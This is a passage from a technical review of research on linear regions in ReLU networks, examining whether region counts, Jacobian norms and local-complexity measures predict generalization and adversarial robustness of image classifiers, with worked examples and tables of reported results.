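A unit can switch many times only if a(t) repeatedly rises and falls past the same level and b is near that level. If the slope a′ is moderate and the bias is not concentrated in a narrow range, each unit switches a limited number of times per unit of length. Summed over all units, the expected number of switches is proportional to the path length times the number of units, however the units are divided into layers.

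Hanin and Rolnick counted the regions along lines through the origin and a training image in fully connected MNIST networks. The count was close to the number of hidden units at initialisation and stayed within a small factor of that number during training. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, they extend the result to more dimensions. They predict about N²/2 regions in a plane for a network with N units, or 4,608 for three layers of 32 units, and their counts at initialisation agree. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) lists similar results for maxout networks.

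Goujon, Etemadi and Unser (2024), in *On the number of regions of piecewise linear neural networks*, derive a bound for any piecewise linear activation function. For a ReLU whose weights and bias are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviations σ_w and σ_b, the expected number of switches per unit of length is at most σ_w/(πσ_b) on any path. Later layers see a stretched or shrunken version of the path, which changes how many of their boundaries it crosses. If L independent random layers of W units each stretch a path by an average factor of at most D, the expected density is at most

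λW(1 + D + D² + … + D^(L−1))

where λ is the bound for one unit. With ten layers, the bracket equals 10 when D = 1 but 1,023 when D = 2. Crossing density therefore depends partly on how steep the hidden layers are. Goujon and colleagues point out that independence usually holds at initialisation but not after training.

These results do not give the number of crossings to expect near a particular image, because crossings are unevenly spread. Hanin and Rolnick initialise their MNIST networks with first-layer weights of standard deviation √(2/784), about 0.05, and biases of standard deviation 0.001. On a line through the origin, half of the points where first-layer units switch on or off then lie within 0.02 of the origin, whereas an MNIST digit with pixel values from 0 to 1 lies at an l2 distance of roughly 9. The number of regions on the whole line can therefore match the number of units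 even when hardly any boundaries are near the image.

The bound of Goujon and colleagues allows about 16 switches per unit of length for each of these first-layer ReLUs, but a path reaches that density only at the origin. For a perturbation perpendicular to an image of l2 length 9, the same assumptions give about 0.035 switches per unit of length. A perturbation of length 1 would then cross about 3.5 boundaries in a layer of 100 units, compared with a bound of 1,600. Multiplying all the biases by 10 enlarges every region tenfold, which changes the count on a short segment but not on an infinite line.

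### Does a low count mean little curvature?

The argument that few crossings imply robustness has three premises. The first is that few crossings mean the slope changes little, so there is little curvature. The second is that with little curvature, the slope at the input remains accurate over the whole distance. The third is that if that slope is small and the margin is large, the class boundary must be far away.

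The first premise fails because crossings change the slope of the margin along the path by different amounts, while the crossing count counts each one as 1. When a unit switches on, the slope changes by the derivative of the margin with respect to the unit's output, multiplied by the rate at which the unit's sum is rising. When a unit switches off, such a product is removed from the slope.

Suppose the margin starts at m(0) with slope s₀, and the slope changes by Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on at distances t₁, t₂ and so on. At a distance r beyond all of these switches, the margin is

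m(r) = m(0) + s₀r + Σ Δᵢ(r − tᵢ)

The first two terms are the linear prediction, and the sum is its error. For g at x = 0, the only crossing is at 0.5, where the slope changes by −2. By x = 0.952, this change has lowered the margin by 0.905, while the original slope has lowered it by only 0.095. This one crossing makes the linearised distance ten times too large.

A count can also be high when the error is close to zero. Replacing every hidden unit with two identical copies and halving all the copies' outgoing weights doubles the crossing count. The function, its slopes and every robust radius stay the same, because each later unit receives the same total as before. Counting distinct regions instead of switching units would remove this effect, since both copies switch at the same point, but moving the two switching points slightly apart restores it. For example, replacing 2·max(0, x − 0.5)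 in g with max(0, x − 0.499) + max(0, x − 0.501) adds a region to the path and changes the function only between 0.499 and 0.501.

The table compares several one-input networks on the segment from 0 to 1. All have a margin of 1 at x = 0. Each "weak unit" lowers the slope by 0.00001, and these units switch at evenly spaced points between 0.005 and 0.5.

| Network | Crossings | Slope at 0 | Total size of slope changes | Robust radius |
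|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 10x | 0 | −10 | 0 | 0.1 |
| g | 1 | −0.1 | 2 | 0.952 |
| g with every unit duplicated | 2 | −0.1 | 2 | 0.952 |
| g with the steep unit split | 2 | −0.1 | 2 | 0.952 |
| g with 100 weak units added | 101 | −0.1 | 2.001 | 0.952 |
| h | 1 | −2 | 2 | infinite |

Dividing the count by the number of hidden units corrects for exact duplication, but adding units that never switch near the data then lowers the ratio without affecting the function. Novak and colleagues found that networks of different sizes cannot be compared by the raw count alone.

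Novak and colleagues also describe measuring the total change in the gradient along the path, which accounts for the size of each crossing. They counted transitions instead partly because finding gradients at many points on a path takes a lot of computation. The total slope change in the table is the one-input version of this measure. Duplicating or splitting units does not affect it, and weak units barely do. But it is the same for g and h, because both slopes change by 2 in absolute value, even though the change makes g fall faster and stops h from falling. The robust radius depends on both the sign and the position of each change. If the steep unit in g switched at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the radius would be 1.333.

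### Does little curvature make the local slope reliable?

If a segment starting at the input crosses no region boundaries, the slope at the input predicts the margin exactly at every point on that segment, but the prediction can fail in other directions. For example, a network with inputs x and y might have the margin 1 − 2·max(0, y − 0.1). Starting from the origin, changing x by any amount crosses no boundary, and the slope stays at zero. Increasing y by 0.6 crosses the boundary at y = 0.1 and reduces the margin to zero.

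Random perturbations make this problem worse in high dimensions, because they move the input very little in any fixed direction. If a 784-pixel image is 0.1 away from the nearest boundary of a first-layer unit, random noise must typically have a length of about 2.8 to reach that boundary. A low count between an image and a noisy copy may therefore mean only that the noise was mostly parallel to the boundaries.

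Counting the regions between an input and an adversarial example avoids this problem, but it requires running an attack first, and the attack already gives an upper bound on the robust radius. The count can then help explain why the attack succeeded. Sotoudeh and Thakur used ExactLine around test images to reject a basic assumption of the "linear explanation", which attributes adversarial examples to networks behaving too linearly. They also found markedly less non-linearity in networks trained with DiffAI, a method for making networks provably robust, and suggested that this may contribute to their robustness. DiffAI training can also change the margins and slopes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reduced non-linearity.

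### Does a reliable slope mean a large radius?

If the network is linear in every direction out to the decision boundary, the linearised distance equals the robust radius, so the third premise is correct. But this distance depends on the margin and the slope, which the crossing count does not measure. A linear classifier can therefore be fragile even though it has no crossings.

*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* gives an example with square images of d pixels. Images in one class contain a vertical line and are brighter by a small amount a at every pixel, while images in the other contain a horizontal line and are darker by a at every pixel. A linear classifier can label all the images correctly by adding up the pixels, but its robust radius is only √d·a, or 0.028 for 784 pixels and a = 0.001. No linear classifier that labels every image correctly is robust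 here, so a robust ReLU network would need units that switch.

Robustness can require many linear regions. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) proves that a ReLU network needs exponentially many of them to robustly separate two classes that lie on concentric spheres. The decision boundary consists of flat pieces, at most one per activation region, which must fit between the spheres without coming too close to either.

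In the two-dimensional version, the classes lie on circles of radius 1 and 2. A square decision boundary can separate them, but even the best-placed square leaves some points with a robust radius of no more than 0.24. To give every point a radius of at least 0.45, the decision boundary must stay between radii 1.45 and 1.55. A straight piece within that ring covers an angle of at most 41 degrees, so the boundary needs at least nine pieces. A network with more regions can therefore be more robust here. However, the theorem is about the number of regions in the whole space, so it does not imply that a robust network must have many region boundaries near each input.

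### What a count can establish without the slope changes

Knowing the crossing count, the margin and the slope at the input is still not enough to estimate the radius. Consider all networks of the form

1 − 0.1x − A·max(0, x − 0.5)

Networks with one input x and a margin of 1 − 0.1x − A·max(0, x − 0.5) all have a margin of 1 and a slope of −0.1 at x = 0. For any non-zero A, there is one region boundary between 0 and 1, at x = 0.5. When A is very large and positive, the class changes just after this boundary. When A = −0.1, the ReLU term cancels the slope and the class never changes. The robust radius at x = 0 therefore ranges from just over 0.5 to infinity, although the region count is the same. The lower limit comes from the position of the first boundary, which is used in the single-region certificate but is not part of the count.

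A count of zero is more informative if it covers a whole ball and comes from an exact method, because the ball then lies inside one linear region and the single-region certificate applies. A count of zero on one segment doesn't guarantee that the whole ball lies inside one region.

A positive count becomes useful when the slope change at each crossing is also bounded. If no change exceeds J in absolute value and a segment of length r has k crossings, the linear prediction is wrong by at most kJr at the far end. For g, k = 1 and J = 2, so the margin to the right of x = 0 is at least 1 − 0.1r − 2r, which stays positive up to r = 0.476. The local Lipschitz bound for a ball of radius 1 guarantees the same distance. But computing J requires the slope changes, and once ExactLine has divided a segment into pieces, the network's outputs at the ends of the pieces give the exact margin along the segment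 without the count.

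## What the measures show across trained networks

So far, the examples where the two measures were misleading have been small networks built by hand. If trained networks rarely resemble these, a slope or a region count could still be useful in practice. Three studies published between 2018 and 2022 measured slopes and regions in trained image classifiers and related them to accuracy on ordinary images. None reported how much an image must change before the network classifies it differently.

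### Generalization and adversarial robustness

Generalization is a network's ability to classify new images from the same source as its training images. Researchers usually measure it by the generalization gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. Neither accuracy involves an attacker, unlike robust accuracy.

Suppose a network classifies all its training images and 95% of its test images correctly, but every image has an adversarial example within ε. The generalization gap is only five percentage points, yet robust accuracy is zero. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) argues that adding all the perturbed copies can make a dataset much harder to fit, so a network that only has to fit the originals will learn simple features and ignore the more complex ones needed for robustness.

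### Novak and colleagues' experiments

Novak and colleagues wanted to explain why large networks often generalize better than small ones, even though large networks can fit many more functions. They measured the Frobenius norm of the probability Jacobian, averaged over test images, and the number of transitions between linear regions along a path through shifted copies of each image. They describe their subject as "average-case sensitivity" and contrast it with work on adversarial examples, which concerns highly specific perturbations. They ran no adversarial attacks, and they call a trained network "robust" near its training data only in the sense that both measures are low there.

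Their first experiment compared points near the training data with points far from it. They trained 128 ReLU networks on MNIST, each with 20 layers of 200 units, and averaged the networks' measurements at each point along three kinds of ellipse in the input space. One kind passed through three training images of different digits, another through three images of the same digit, and the third through random locations. Both measures fell sharply near the training images. They were higher between images of different digits than between images of the same digit. The Jacobian norm stayed roughly constant along the random ellipses.

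Confidence may explain part of the fall in the Jacobian norm. These networks classified every training image correctly, probably with probabilities close to 1, where softmax shrinks the probability Jacobian even if the logits are steep. The transition count does not depend on softmax, so it is better evidence that the function itself is simpler near the data. But an attacker moves away from the original image, and the function may become steeper along the way, as g does.

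Next, Novak and colleagues trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 that differed in only one respect:

- true or random training labels
- with or without data augmentation, which here meant adding shifted and flipped copies of the images
- ReLUs or units that level off at both ends
- small batches of images or the whole training set at each step

The comparisons included only pairs in which both networks reached 100% training accuracy, except in the augmentation experiment, where few networks did. In all four comparisons, the option that improved generalization also lowered the Jacobian norm. The transition count was also lower in the first three comparisons, but not in the last.

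### 2,160 networks with perfect training accuracy

In the largest experiment, Novak and colleagues trained 335,671 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with random combinations of settings. Widths ranged from 1 to 65,536 units and depths from 2 to 65 layers, with five activation functions and five optimisers. For CIFAR-10, they analysed the 2,160 networks that had learned every training label, so each network's generalization gap was its error rate on the test images.

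Networks with a larger Jacobian norm tended to have a larger gap. Novak and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-100 and, in a smaller experiment, on other datasets. They present these results as scatter plots without correlation coefficients, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation in the gap the norm explains.

The transition count did not generally correlate with the gap, either for these 2,160 networks or for 2,097 networks trained on CIFAR-100. The count depends strongly on the number of units, and the network that generalized best had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data. A measure that grows with network size therefore tends to make networks that generalize well look complex.

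The networks had no biases, which also limits how far the counts apply to ordinary networks. Without biases, multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies every ReLU's sum by a positive number, so no ReLU switches on or off along a ray from the origin.

The correlation between the Jacobian norm and the gap may also partly reflect the networks' confidence. Novak and colleagues measured the norm on test images, where it tends to be high if the network is unsure between classes. A network that is unsure about many test images will probably misclassify many of them, even if its logits are no steeper than those of a better network.

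### Predictions for individual images

Novak and colleagues also checked whether the norm could identify individual errors, using 1,000 test images and five randomly chosen networks per dataset. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified. Low norms were a less reliable sign of correct classification, because the confidently misclassified images mentioned earlier also had low norms. Networks trained with a squared-error loss showed a similar but noisier pattern.

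A confidently misclassified image may have a large robust radius, because changing the wrong prediction may take a large perturbation. The image still counts as an error in robust accuracy.

### Later evidence on the Jacobian norm

Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, extended Novak and colleagues' result to convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers. They studied double descent, a pattern in which test error falls, rises and falls again as networks get wider, with a peak near the width at which the network can just fit every training label. They trained networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with up to 20% of the training labels randomly changed, and computed the root mean square of the logit Jacobian's operator norm over the training images. This value rose and fell with the test error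 in every setting and peaked near the same width.

This study used logits and training images, so uncertainty about test images cannot explain its result. The scale of the logits might explain it, because the study does not divide the norm by the margin. In networks near the peak, the norm kept growing during training, and some of that growth could come from larger logits.

*On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation* (2023) found that the Jacobian norm and the generalisation gap both fell as regularisation became stronger. It also discusses cases in which the norm is small but the gap is large. Its explanation is that the Jacobian at the data no longer approximates the network's Lipschitz constant well, because the function is much steeper elsewhere.

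The link between Jacobian norms and generalization has held up well enough for researchers to build on it. *Why neural networks find simple solutions* (2022) defines a network's geometric complexity as the mean squared Frobenius norm of its logit Jacobian over a dataset. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) still cites Novak and colleagues as evidence that geometric complexity correlates strongly with generalization.

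### Accurate region counts in larger networks

Novak and colleagues counted transitions between evenly spaced samples, which can miss narrow regions, so their count might have failed because it was inaccurate. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues, 2022) tested this possibility on two networks for colour images: VGG8, a convolutional network with about 174,000 parameters, and a narrow ResNet18 with about 700,000.

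Their algorithm moves along a line from one region boundary to the next and finds every region longer than a small threshold. They applied it to 1,024 closed paths, each connecting a training image to copies shifted by up to four pixels. Counting regions at this scale takes a lot of computation. For VGG8, an average path crossed close to 78,000 regions, which is also roughly the number of forward passes needed to train the network for 200 epochs. Processing 1,024 line segments at a time made the work manageable.

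They compared the count with a measure called absolute deviation. For each straight segment of the path, this measure is the area between the network's actual output and a line joining its outputs at the segment's two ends. Long regions where the output is far from the line contribute a lot. Regions that barely change the slope add almost nothing.

For g on the segment from 0 to 1, the straight line runs from 1 to −0.1. The largest difference between g and the line is 0.5, at x = 0.5, and the area between them is 0.25. Adding the 100 weak units raises the number of crossings from 1 to 101 but the area only to 0.2501. Absolute deviation thus solves the problem of unimportant regions, but it still does not measure robustness. The area for h, which never changes class, is 0.21, close to that for g. The network 1 − 10x has an area of zero even though it changes class at 0.1.

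Gamba and colleagues then compared networks that should differ in how non-linear they are. For example, fitting random labels should require a more complicated function than fitting correct ones. Each row of the table lists first the network they expected to be more non-linear, then gives the percentage of paths on which each measure was higher for that network. All results are for CIFAR-10.

| Comparison | VGG8, deviation | VGG8, count | ResNet18, deviation | ResNet18, count |
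|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation or augmentation | 98% | 66% | 100% | 3% |
| 20% noisy labels or none | 100% | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| 100% noisy labels or none | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Trained or untrained | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |

Noisy labels increased the region count in ResNet18 but reduced it in VGG8. Random labels were associated with more transitions in Novak and colleagues' paired experiments, but the VGG8 result shows that this pattern does not always hold. Across individual paths, the rank correlation between the count and absolute deviation was only between −0.15 and 0.27. Better counting therefore did not make the count reliable, even within a single architecture.

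Absolute deviation was also limited, since it did not separate 40% from 60% label noise in VGG8, or 60% from 80% in ResNet18. Gamba and colleagues present it as a benchmark for testing the region count, not as a new way to predict generalization.

They also trained ResNet18 at different widths with 20% noisy labels. Test error and absolute deviation both peaked at the width where the network first fit all the labels, then fell. The region count rose steadily with width, but neighbouring regions were more alike in the widest networks. This confirms Novak and colleagues' finding that the count cannot be used to compare networks of different sizes.

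### Similar accuracy, different regions

In *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) examined how much linear regions can differ between networks with similar accuracy. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs on MNIST with batch normalisation (which rescales each unit's sums during training), with dropout (which switches off random units during training), and with neither. They trained each version at two learning rates, and all six networks had a test accuracy between 97.5% and 98.3%.

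The networks had very different linear regions. Zhang and Wu measured how narrow each region was by computing the largest ball that fits inside it. Batch normalisation gave the smallest balls, while dropout made regions narrower mainly near the decision boundaries. For each of 1,000 test images, they also used convex optimisation to count how many of the ten classes the network predicts somewhere within the image's region.

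| Network | Test accuracy | Classes per region |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, learning rate 0.001 | 97.8% | 1.12 |
| Plain, learning rate 0.0001 | 98.0% | 8.77 |
| Batch normalisation, 0.001 | 97.9% | 1.08 |
| Batch normalisation, 0.0001 | 98.3% | 2.62 |
| Dropout, 0.001 | 97.5% | 1.01 |
| Dropout, 0.0001 | 98.2% | 1.05 |

Changing the learning rate of the plain network raised the average number of classes per region from about one to almost nine, while accuracy changed by 0.2 percentage points. This contradicts Hanin and Rolnick's conjecture that a network is unlikely to classify two points in the same region differently. Bastani and colleagues search for adversarial examples within a single region. The result also shows that this search may succeed for most images in one network and for very few in another with nearly the same accuracy.

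One cannot tell which network is more robust from the number of classes in a region. In the plain networks, the farthest point Zhang and Wu found in an image's region was on average about 24 to 26 from the image in l2 distance, with pixel values from −1 to 1. An attack of l2 size 0.3 on the usual 0-to-1 scale has size 0.6 on this one. A region can therefore contain another class that is far beyond the reach of any small perturbation. A region with only one class, on the other hand, may end just before a decision boundary. Zhang and Wu used PGD only to locate regions on the boundary between an image and its adversarial example, and they report no robust accuracy.

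Small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 had accuracies between 68.2% and 70.1%. Their average number of classes per region was 7.8 with plain training, 10.0 with batch normalisation and 2.9 with dropout. Batch normalisation had reduced this number on MNIST, so its effect depends on the network and the data.

Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, also found very different region counts at similar accuracy. They counted regions on a plane through three images, in small networks trained with and without labels. On Fashion-MNIST, an ordinary classifier had 78,178 regions and 80.1% accuracy, while a network trained to place images of the same class close together had 41,413 regions and 82.0% accuracy. They conclude that region measurements can be reliable indicators of model performance, but their results across methods do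 not support this well. On MNIST, SimCLR, which trains without labels, had 4,297 regions and 83.5% accuracy, while MoCo, a similar method, had twice as many regions and 66.4% accuracy.

Muthivhi and van Zyl also cite Croce and colleagues for the view that fewer regions bring better robustness. However, Croce and colleagues trained networks to increase the distance from an input to the faces of its region, not to reduce the number of regions, and the loss term for this hardly changed the distance at which attacks succeeded. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) surveys other studies that follow region density during training, some of which measure adversarial robustness.

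### When generalization and robustness diverge

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) found that generalization and robustness can move in opposite directions, so the correlation Novak and colleagues found between low slope and good generalization is not reliable evidence about robustness. The paper compared several training methods and estimated how much each network's output changes near an image. Adversarial training and two related methods, TRADES and robust self-training, produced the smoothest and most robust networks, but these networks also had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Novak and colleagues' correlation would have wrongly predicted smaller gaps for these smoother networks.

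A classifier can be both accurate and robust on these data. Yang and colleagues found that the closest CIFAR-10 test and training images with different labels were 0.220 apart in l-infinity distance, about seven times the usual attack size of 0.031. They prove that if all classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and robust up to distance r. This classifier chooses the class nearest to the input. Moving the input by less than r changes its distance to each class by less than r, which is not enough to make another class the nearest. They attribute the gap between this result and practice to the training methods, and adding dropout to the robust methods narrowed the gap.

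A limit on the slope does not guarantee robustness either. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) discusses Lipschitz networks, whose architecture ensures that the output never changes by more than the input does. It finds that networks with such architectures can fit their training data and generalize without being robust. This is possible because the linearised distance can be small even when the slope is at most 1, if the margin is small.

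The same change to a network can affect performance on ordinary images and performance under attack by different amounts. In *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks* (2024), a stronger penalty on the Jacobian kept improving performance under attack after performance on ordinary images had nearly leveled off. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) compares training algorithms that generalize about equally well in ordinary training. It reports that robust training leaves a large gap between robust accuracy on training data and on test data, and that the result depends on the norm. A boundary that is as far as possible from the training images in l2 distance may still fail under l-infinity perturbations.

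*Fantastic Robustness Measures* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) tested on a large scale how well measures based on margin, smoothness and flatness predict that robust generalization gap. *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) cites those results and those of Yang and colleagues to warn that increasing the margin beyond some threshold may make robust generalization worse. But even this gap does not measure robustness itself, because a network that fails under attack on every training and test image has a gap of zero.

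## Region density near the data during training

Most of the experiments described so far measured networks after training, but linear regions also move during training. Several recent papers track how densely the region boundaries lie around the data as training proceeds, and attack the network at regular intervals. They report that accuracy under attack rises late in training, at about the time the boundaries move away from the data.

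Grokking is an improvement in test accuracy that comes long after a network has learned its training data. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) attacked test images with PGD throughout training and found a similar delay in accuracy under attack, which they call delayed robustness. They explain it with local complexity, a measure that reflects how many unit boundaries lie near an image.

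### Counting the units that switch near an image

Local complexity, as Humayun and colleagues define it, is a count of hidden units. The calculation for one image has four steps:

1. Choose P random directions at right angles to one another, and move the image a distance r both ways along each. The resulting 2P points form a cross-shaped frame around the image. The usual settings are P = 25 and r = 0.005, which give 50 points.
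2. Compute the sum inside each first-layer unit at every point of the frame. Count the unit if its sum is positive at some points and negative at others.
3. Apply the ReLUs, treat the resulting points as the frame for the next layer, and count that layer's units in the same way.
4. Continue to the last hidden layer and add up the counts.

In the first layer, the count is exact for the shape the frame encloses. Each unit's pre-activation is linear in the input, so a unit's boundary that cuts through the shape has corners on both sides. This does not hold in deeper layers, because earlier ReLUs bend the shape between its corners.

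The error occurs in the one-input network v, whose second-layer unit is on only between 0.35 and 0.45. A frame around x = 0.4 with r = 0.08 has corners at 0.32 and 0.48. The sum for the first-layer unit that switches at 0.4 has opposite signs at the two corners, so the method counts that unit. The sum for the second-layer unit is −0.03 at both corners, so the method misses it even though it switches twice inside the frame.

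Small frames reduce this error. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, Humayun and colleagues found little distortion for r up to 0.014, but the distortion grew almost exponentially with depth for larger frames. They also compared the measure with exact region counts at 20 stages of training in a small MNIST network, and the two curves had the same shape.

Such a small frame covers very little of the region an attacker can reach. Its corners are 0.005 from the image in l2 distance, while changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03 moves it by 1.66. The frame also has only 25 random directions in a 3,072-dimensional space, and none is likely to point directly at a given boundary. It typically detects a first-layer boundary only within about 0.0002 of a CIFAR-10 image, or 0.0004 of an MNIST image. Local complexity therefore describes the immediate surroundings of an image and gives no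 information about the distance to the decision boundary. Like the crossing count, it does not measure how much each unit changes the slope.

### A fall, a rise and a second fall

Humayun and colleagues averaged local complexity over about a thousand training images, and also over test images and random points. In most of their networks, it followed the same course:

- It fell soon after training began. This first fall did not occur in networks that started with unusually large weights.
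- It then rose around both training and test images, generally until the network had fit its training data.
- It fell again late in training, and accuracy under PGD began to rise.

In a four-layer network trained on 1,000 MNIST images, the second fall in region density and the rise in PGD accuracy both began after about 10,000 training steps. In an 18-layer residual network (ResNet18) trained on CIFAR-10, PGD accuracy began to rise at about the same point and nearly equalled ordinary test accuracy after 200,000 steps. The same pattern appeared in convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in a ResNet18 trained on Imagenette (ten classes from ImageNet), and in a small language model trained on Shakespeare.

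Local complexity around random points also fell on MNIST, so the boundaries had to be gathering somewhere outside the frames. Humayun and colleagues looked for them with SplineCam, which computes the exact regions on a two-dimensional slice of the input space. On slices through three training images, the boundaries had moved towards the decision boundary, a process they call region migration. In one network, two small areas near the decision boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 regions, while two areas of the same size farther away contained 33,273 and 32,018. Deeper layers contributed more to this pattern than shallow ones.

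The slope was also largest near the decision boundary. Region migration therefore produces functions like the one-input network g, which is nearly flat at the test input and steep just before the class changes. For such functions, the linearised distance is far larger than the true distance to the decision boundary.

Larger batches, wider or deeper networks and more training data all made region migration happen earlier, while more images with random labels delayed it. Humayun and colleagues say they cannot explain why it happens so late. All their experiments used the Adam optimiser.

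### Batch normalisation and the word "always"

When Humayun and colleagues added batch normalisation to their CIFAR-10 networks, delayed robustness did not appear or came much later. Local complexity was higher throughout training, and its second fall was smaller. In a ResNet18 with batch normalisation trained on the full ImageNet, local complexity kept rising.

The formula for batch normalisation explains the higher density. During training, it replaces a unit's sum s with

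γ(s − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of s over the current batch, and γ and β are learned. If β is zero, the unit switches exactly where s equals its batch average. For example, sums of 1, 2 and 6 have a mean of 3, so the unit is on for one image and off for the other two, or the reverse if γ is negative. Among all parallel boundaries, the one through the mean also has the smallest average squared distance to the batch. Batch normalisation thus pulls boundaries towards the data, although a learned β can move them away again.

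This result fits the idea that boundaries near the data hinder robustness, but batch normalisation also changes slopes and margins, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of region density. The result still limits the claim in the paper's title, because most modern convolutional image classifiers use batch normalisation.

Theoretical results also cast doubt on the idea that long training always makes networks robust. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, training ReLU networks with one hidden layer favours non-robust solutions even when robust ones exist. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) reaches a similar result, and cites a proof that training such networks on a single input variable favours functions with few linear regions. The same training method can therefore favour both few regions and non-robust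 classifiers, although the proofs concern different settings.

### What a rise in PGD accuracy can mean

Humayun and colleagues used l-infinity perturbations of 0.03 to 0.20, which are large for networks without adversarial training. Croce and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassified 91% of images under attacks of only 2/255, or about 0.008. The PGD attack on colour images took only ten steps of 0.0156. If it started at the original image, it could change a pixel by at most 0.156, so it could not reach the two largest perturbation sizes.

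Region migration can raise PGD accuracy without making a network more robust. Suppose a one-input network computes roughly 1 − 2x early in training, with many small bends near x = 0, and computes 1 − 10·max(0, x − 0.4) late in training. Both functions reach zero at x = 0.5, so the robust radius at x = 0 has not changed. But the region density near x = 0 has fallen, and the slope there has gone from about −2 to 0. Because of this zero slope, PGD with ε = 0.6 starting from x = 0 never moves in the late network, although it finds an adversarial example in the early one.

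Long training can also cause gradient masking by making the logits very large. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) attributes numerical failures in grokking experiments to such logits.

Humayun and colleagues used AutoAttack to check one experiment, reported in their appendix, in which test accuracy also improved late in training. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose too, so PGD's weaknesses do not explain the whole effect in that experiment. The check does not show that their other networks resist perturbations as large as the PGD results suggest.

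### Local complexity with noisy biases

Niket Patel and Guido Montúfar try to explain these observations in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*. They also use the name "local complexity", but for a different quantity. They keep the weights fixed and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every bias, which shifts the boundaries slightly. They calculate the expected amount of boundary per unit of volume at each input point (length per unit of area when the input space is two-dimensional) and average it over the data distribution.

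Their formula for the density at x is a sum over hidden units:

density at x ≈ Σᵢ E[‖∇zᵢ(x)‖₂ · ρᵢ(zᵢ(x))]

Here zᵢ is unit i's weighted input without its bias, and ρᵢ is the probability density of the level at which the unit switches on. The sum over units includes only those that can affect the output through active units in later layers. A unit contributes a lot if zᵢ changes quickly near x and is close to the unit's switching level.

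In g, the unit max(0, x − 0.5) switches at x = 0.5. With σ = 0.25, it contributes 1.60 at x = 0.5 and 0.22 at x = 0. The other unit switches at x = −10 and contributes practically nothing at either point. The formula does not include the output weights, so a unit that barely changes the slope counts as much as one that changes it a lot.

This definition also depends on how the weights are scaled. Replacing max(0, x − 0.5) with max(0, 10x − 5)/10 leaves the function and its boundary unchanged, but the same noise moves the boundary only a tenth as far. The density at x = 0.5 rises from 1.60 to 16, and at x = 0 it falls almost to zero. Humayun and colleagues' count is the same for both versions, because rescaling does not change the sign of any sum.

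### From region density to the average gradient

Patel and Montúfar prove a bound that links the density to the average norm of the output's gradient over the data:

average gradient norm ≤ (C / (L·c)) × (density + correction terms)

L is the number of layers, and c depends on the noise. The part of the network after each layer has its own Lipschitz constant, and C is the largest of these constants.

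By the chain rule, the output's gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients ∇zᵢ of the units in one layer, with weights determined by the later layers. Its norm is therefore at most C times the sum of the norms ‖∇zᵢ‖. The same norms appear in the formula for the density, so they are usually small when the density is low.

If the later layers amplify their inputs, however, small gradients inside the network can become a large gradient at the output. An example is the network

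101 − 1000·max(0, 0.01x + 0.1)

Near x = 0 the unit is on and the network computes 1 − 10x, so the slope is −10 and the robust radius is only 0.1. With σ = 0.25, the density at x = 0 is just 0.015, because the unit's sum has a slope of 0.01. The output weight multiplies that slope by 1,000.

The density can be low even without amplification. Writing the network as 101 − max(0, 10x + 100) gives exactly the same function with an output weight of −1. In this form, the density at x = 0 is practically zero, because the unit is so far from its switching level that the noise almost never pushes it there. The correction terms in the bound cover this case, but they are so large that the bound is not useful.

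When Patel and Montúfar trained networks on MNIST from weights twice the usual size, the region density and the average gradient fell together late in training. With the usual starting weights, the average gradient sometimes rose while the density fell and accuracy under attack improved. They attribute the rise to growing Lipschitz constants in the later layers. Larger logits could also cause it, since the average gradient is not divided by the margin. In these runs, at least, smaller gradients at the data cannot explain the improved accuracy under attack.

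Patel and Montúfar also argue that small gradients make it harder for attacks such as PGD to find adversarial examples. But this is how gradient masking works, and the effect would raise accuracy under PGD even if the decision boundary did not move.

The two papers report conflicting effects of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Patel and Montúfar prove that small weights limit the density, and in a shallow MNIST network the late fall seemed to come earlier with stronger weight decay. Humayun and colleagues found that strong weight decay delayed or prevented the second fall on MNIST. The papers use different networks and different definitions of density, and either difference could explain the conflict.

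*GrokAlign* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) explains delayed robustness by the direction of the gradient rather than the density of regions. It calls a Jacobian aligned if each row is a multiple of the input x. If the local linear function has gradient w and no constant term, the margin at x is w·x and the linearised l2 distance is w·x/‖w‖₂. This distance is at most ‖x‖₂, with equality only when w points in the same direction as x. The argument covers only one linear region. For an MNIST digit with an l2 length of about 9, the bound is about 9, although attacks on ordinary networks usually succeed within a distance of 1 or 2. The paper's robustness experiment used Gaussian noise on synthetic data with 40,000 input dimensions, where noise is a much weaker test than an attack.

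### A guarantee that needs a single input

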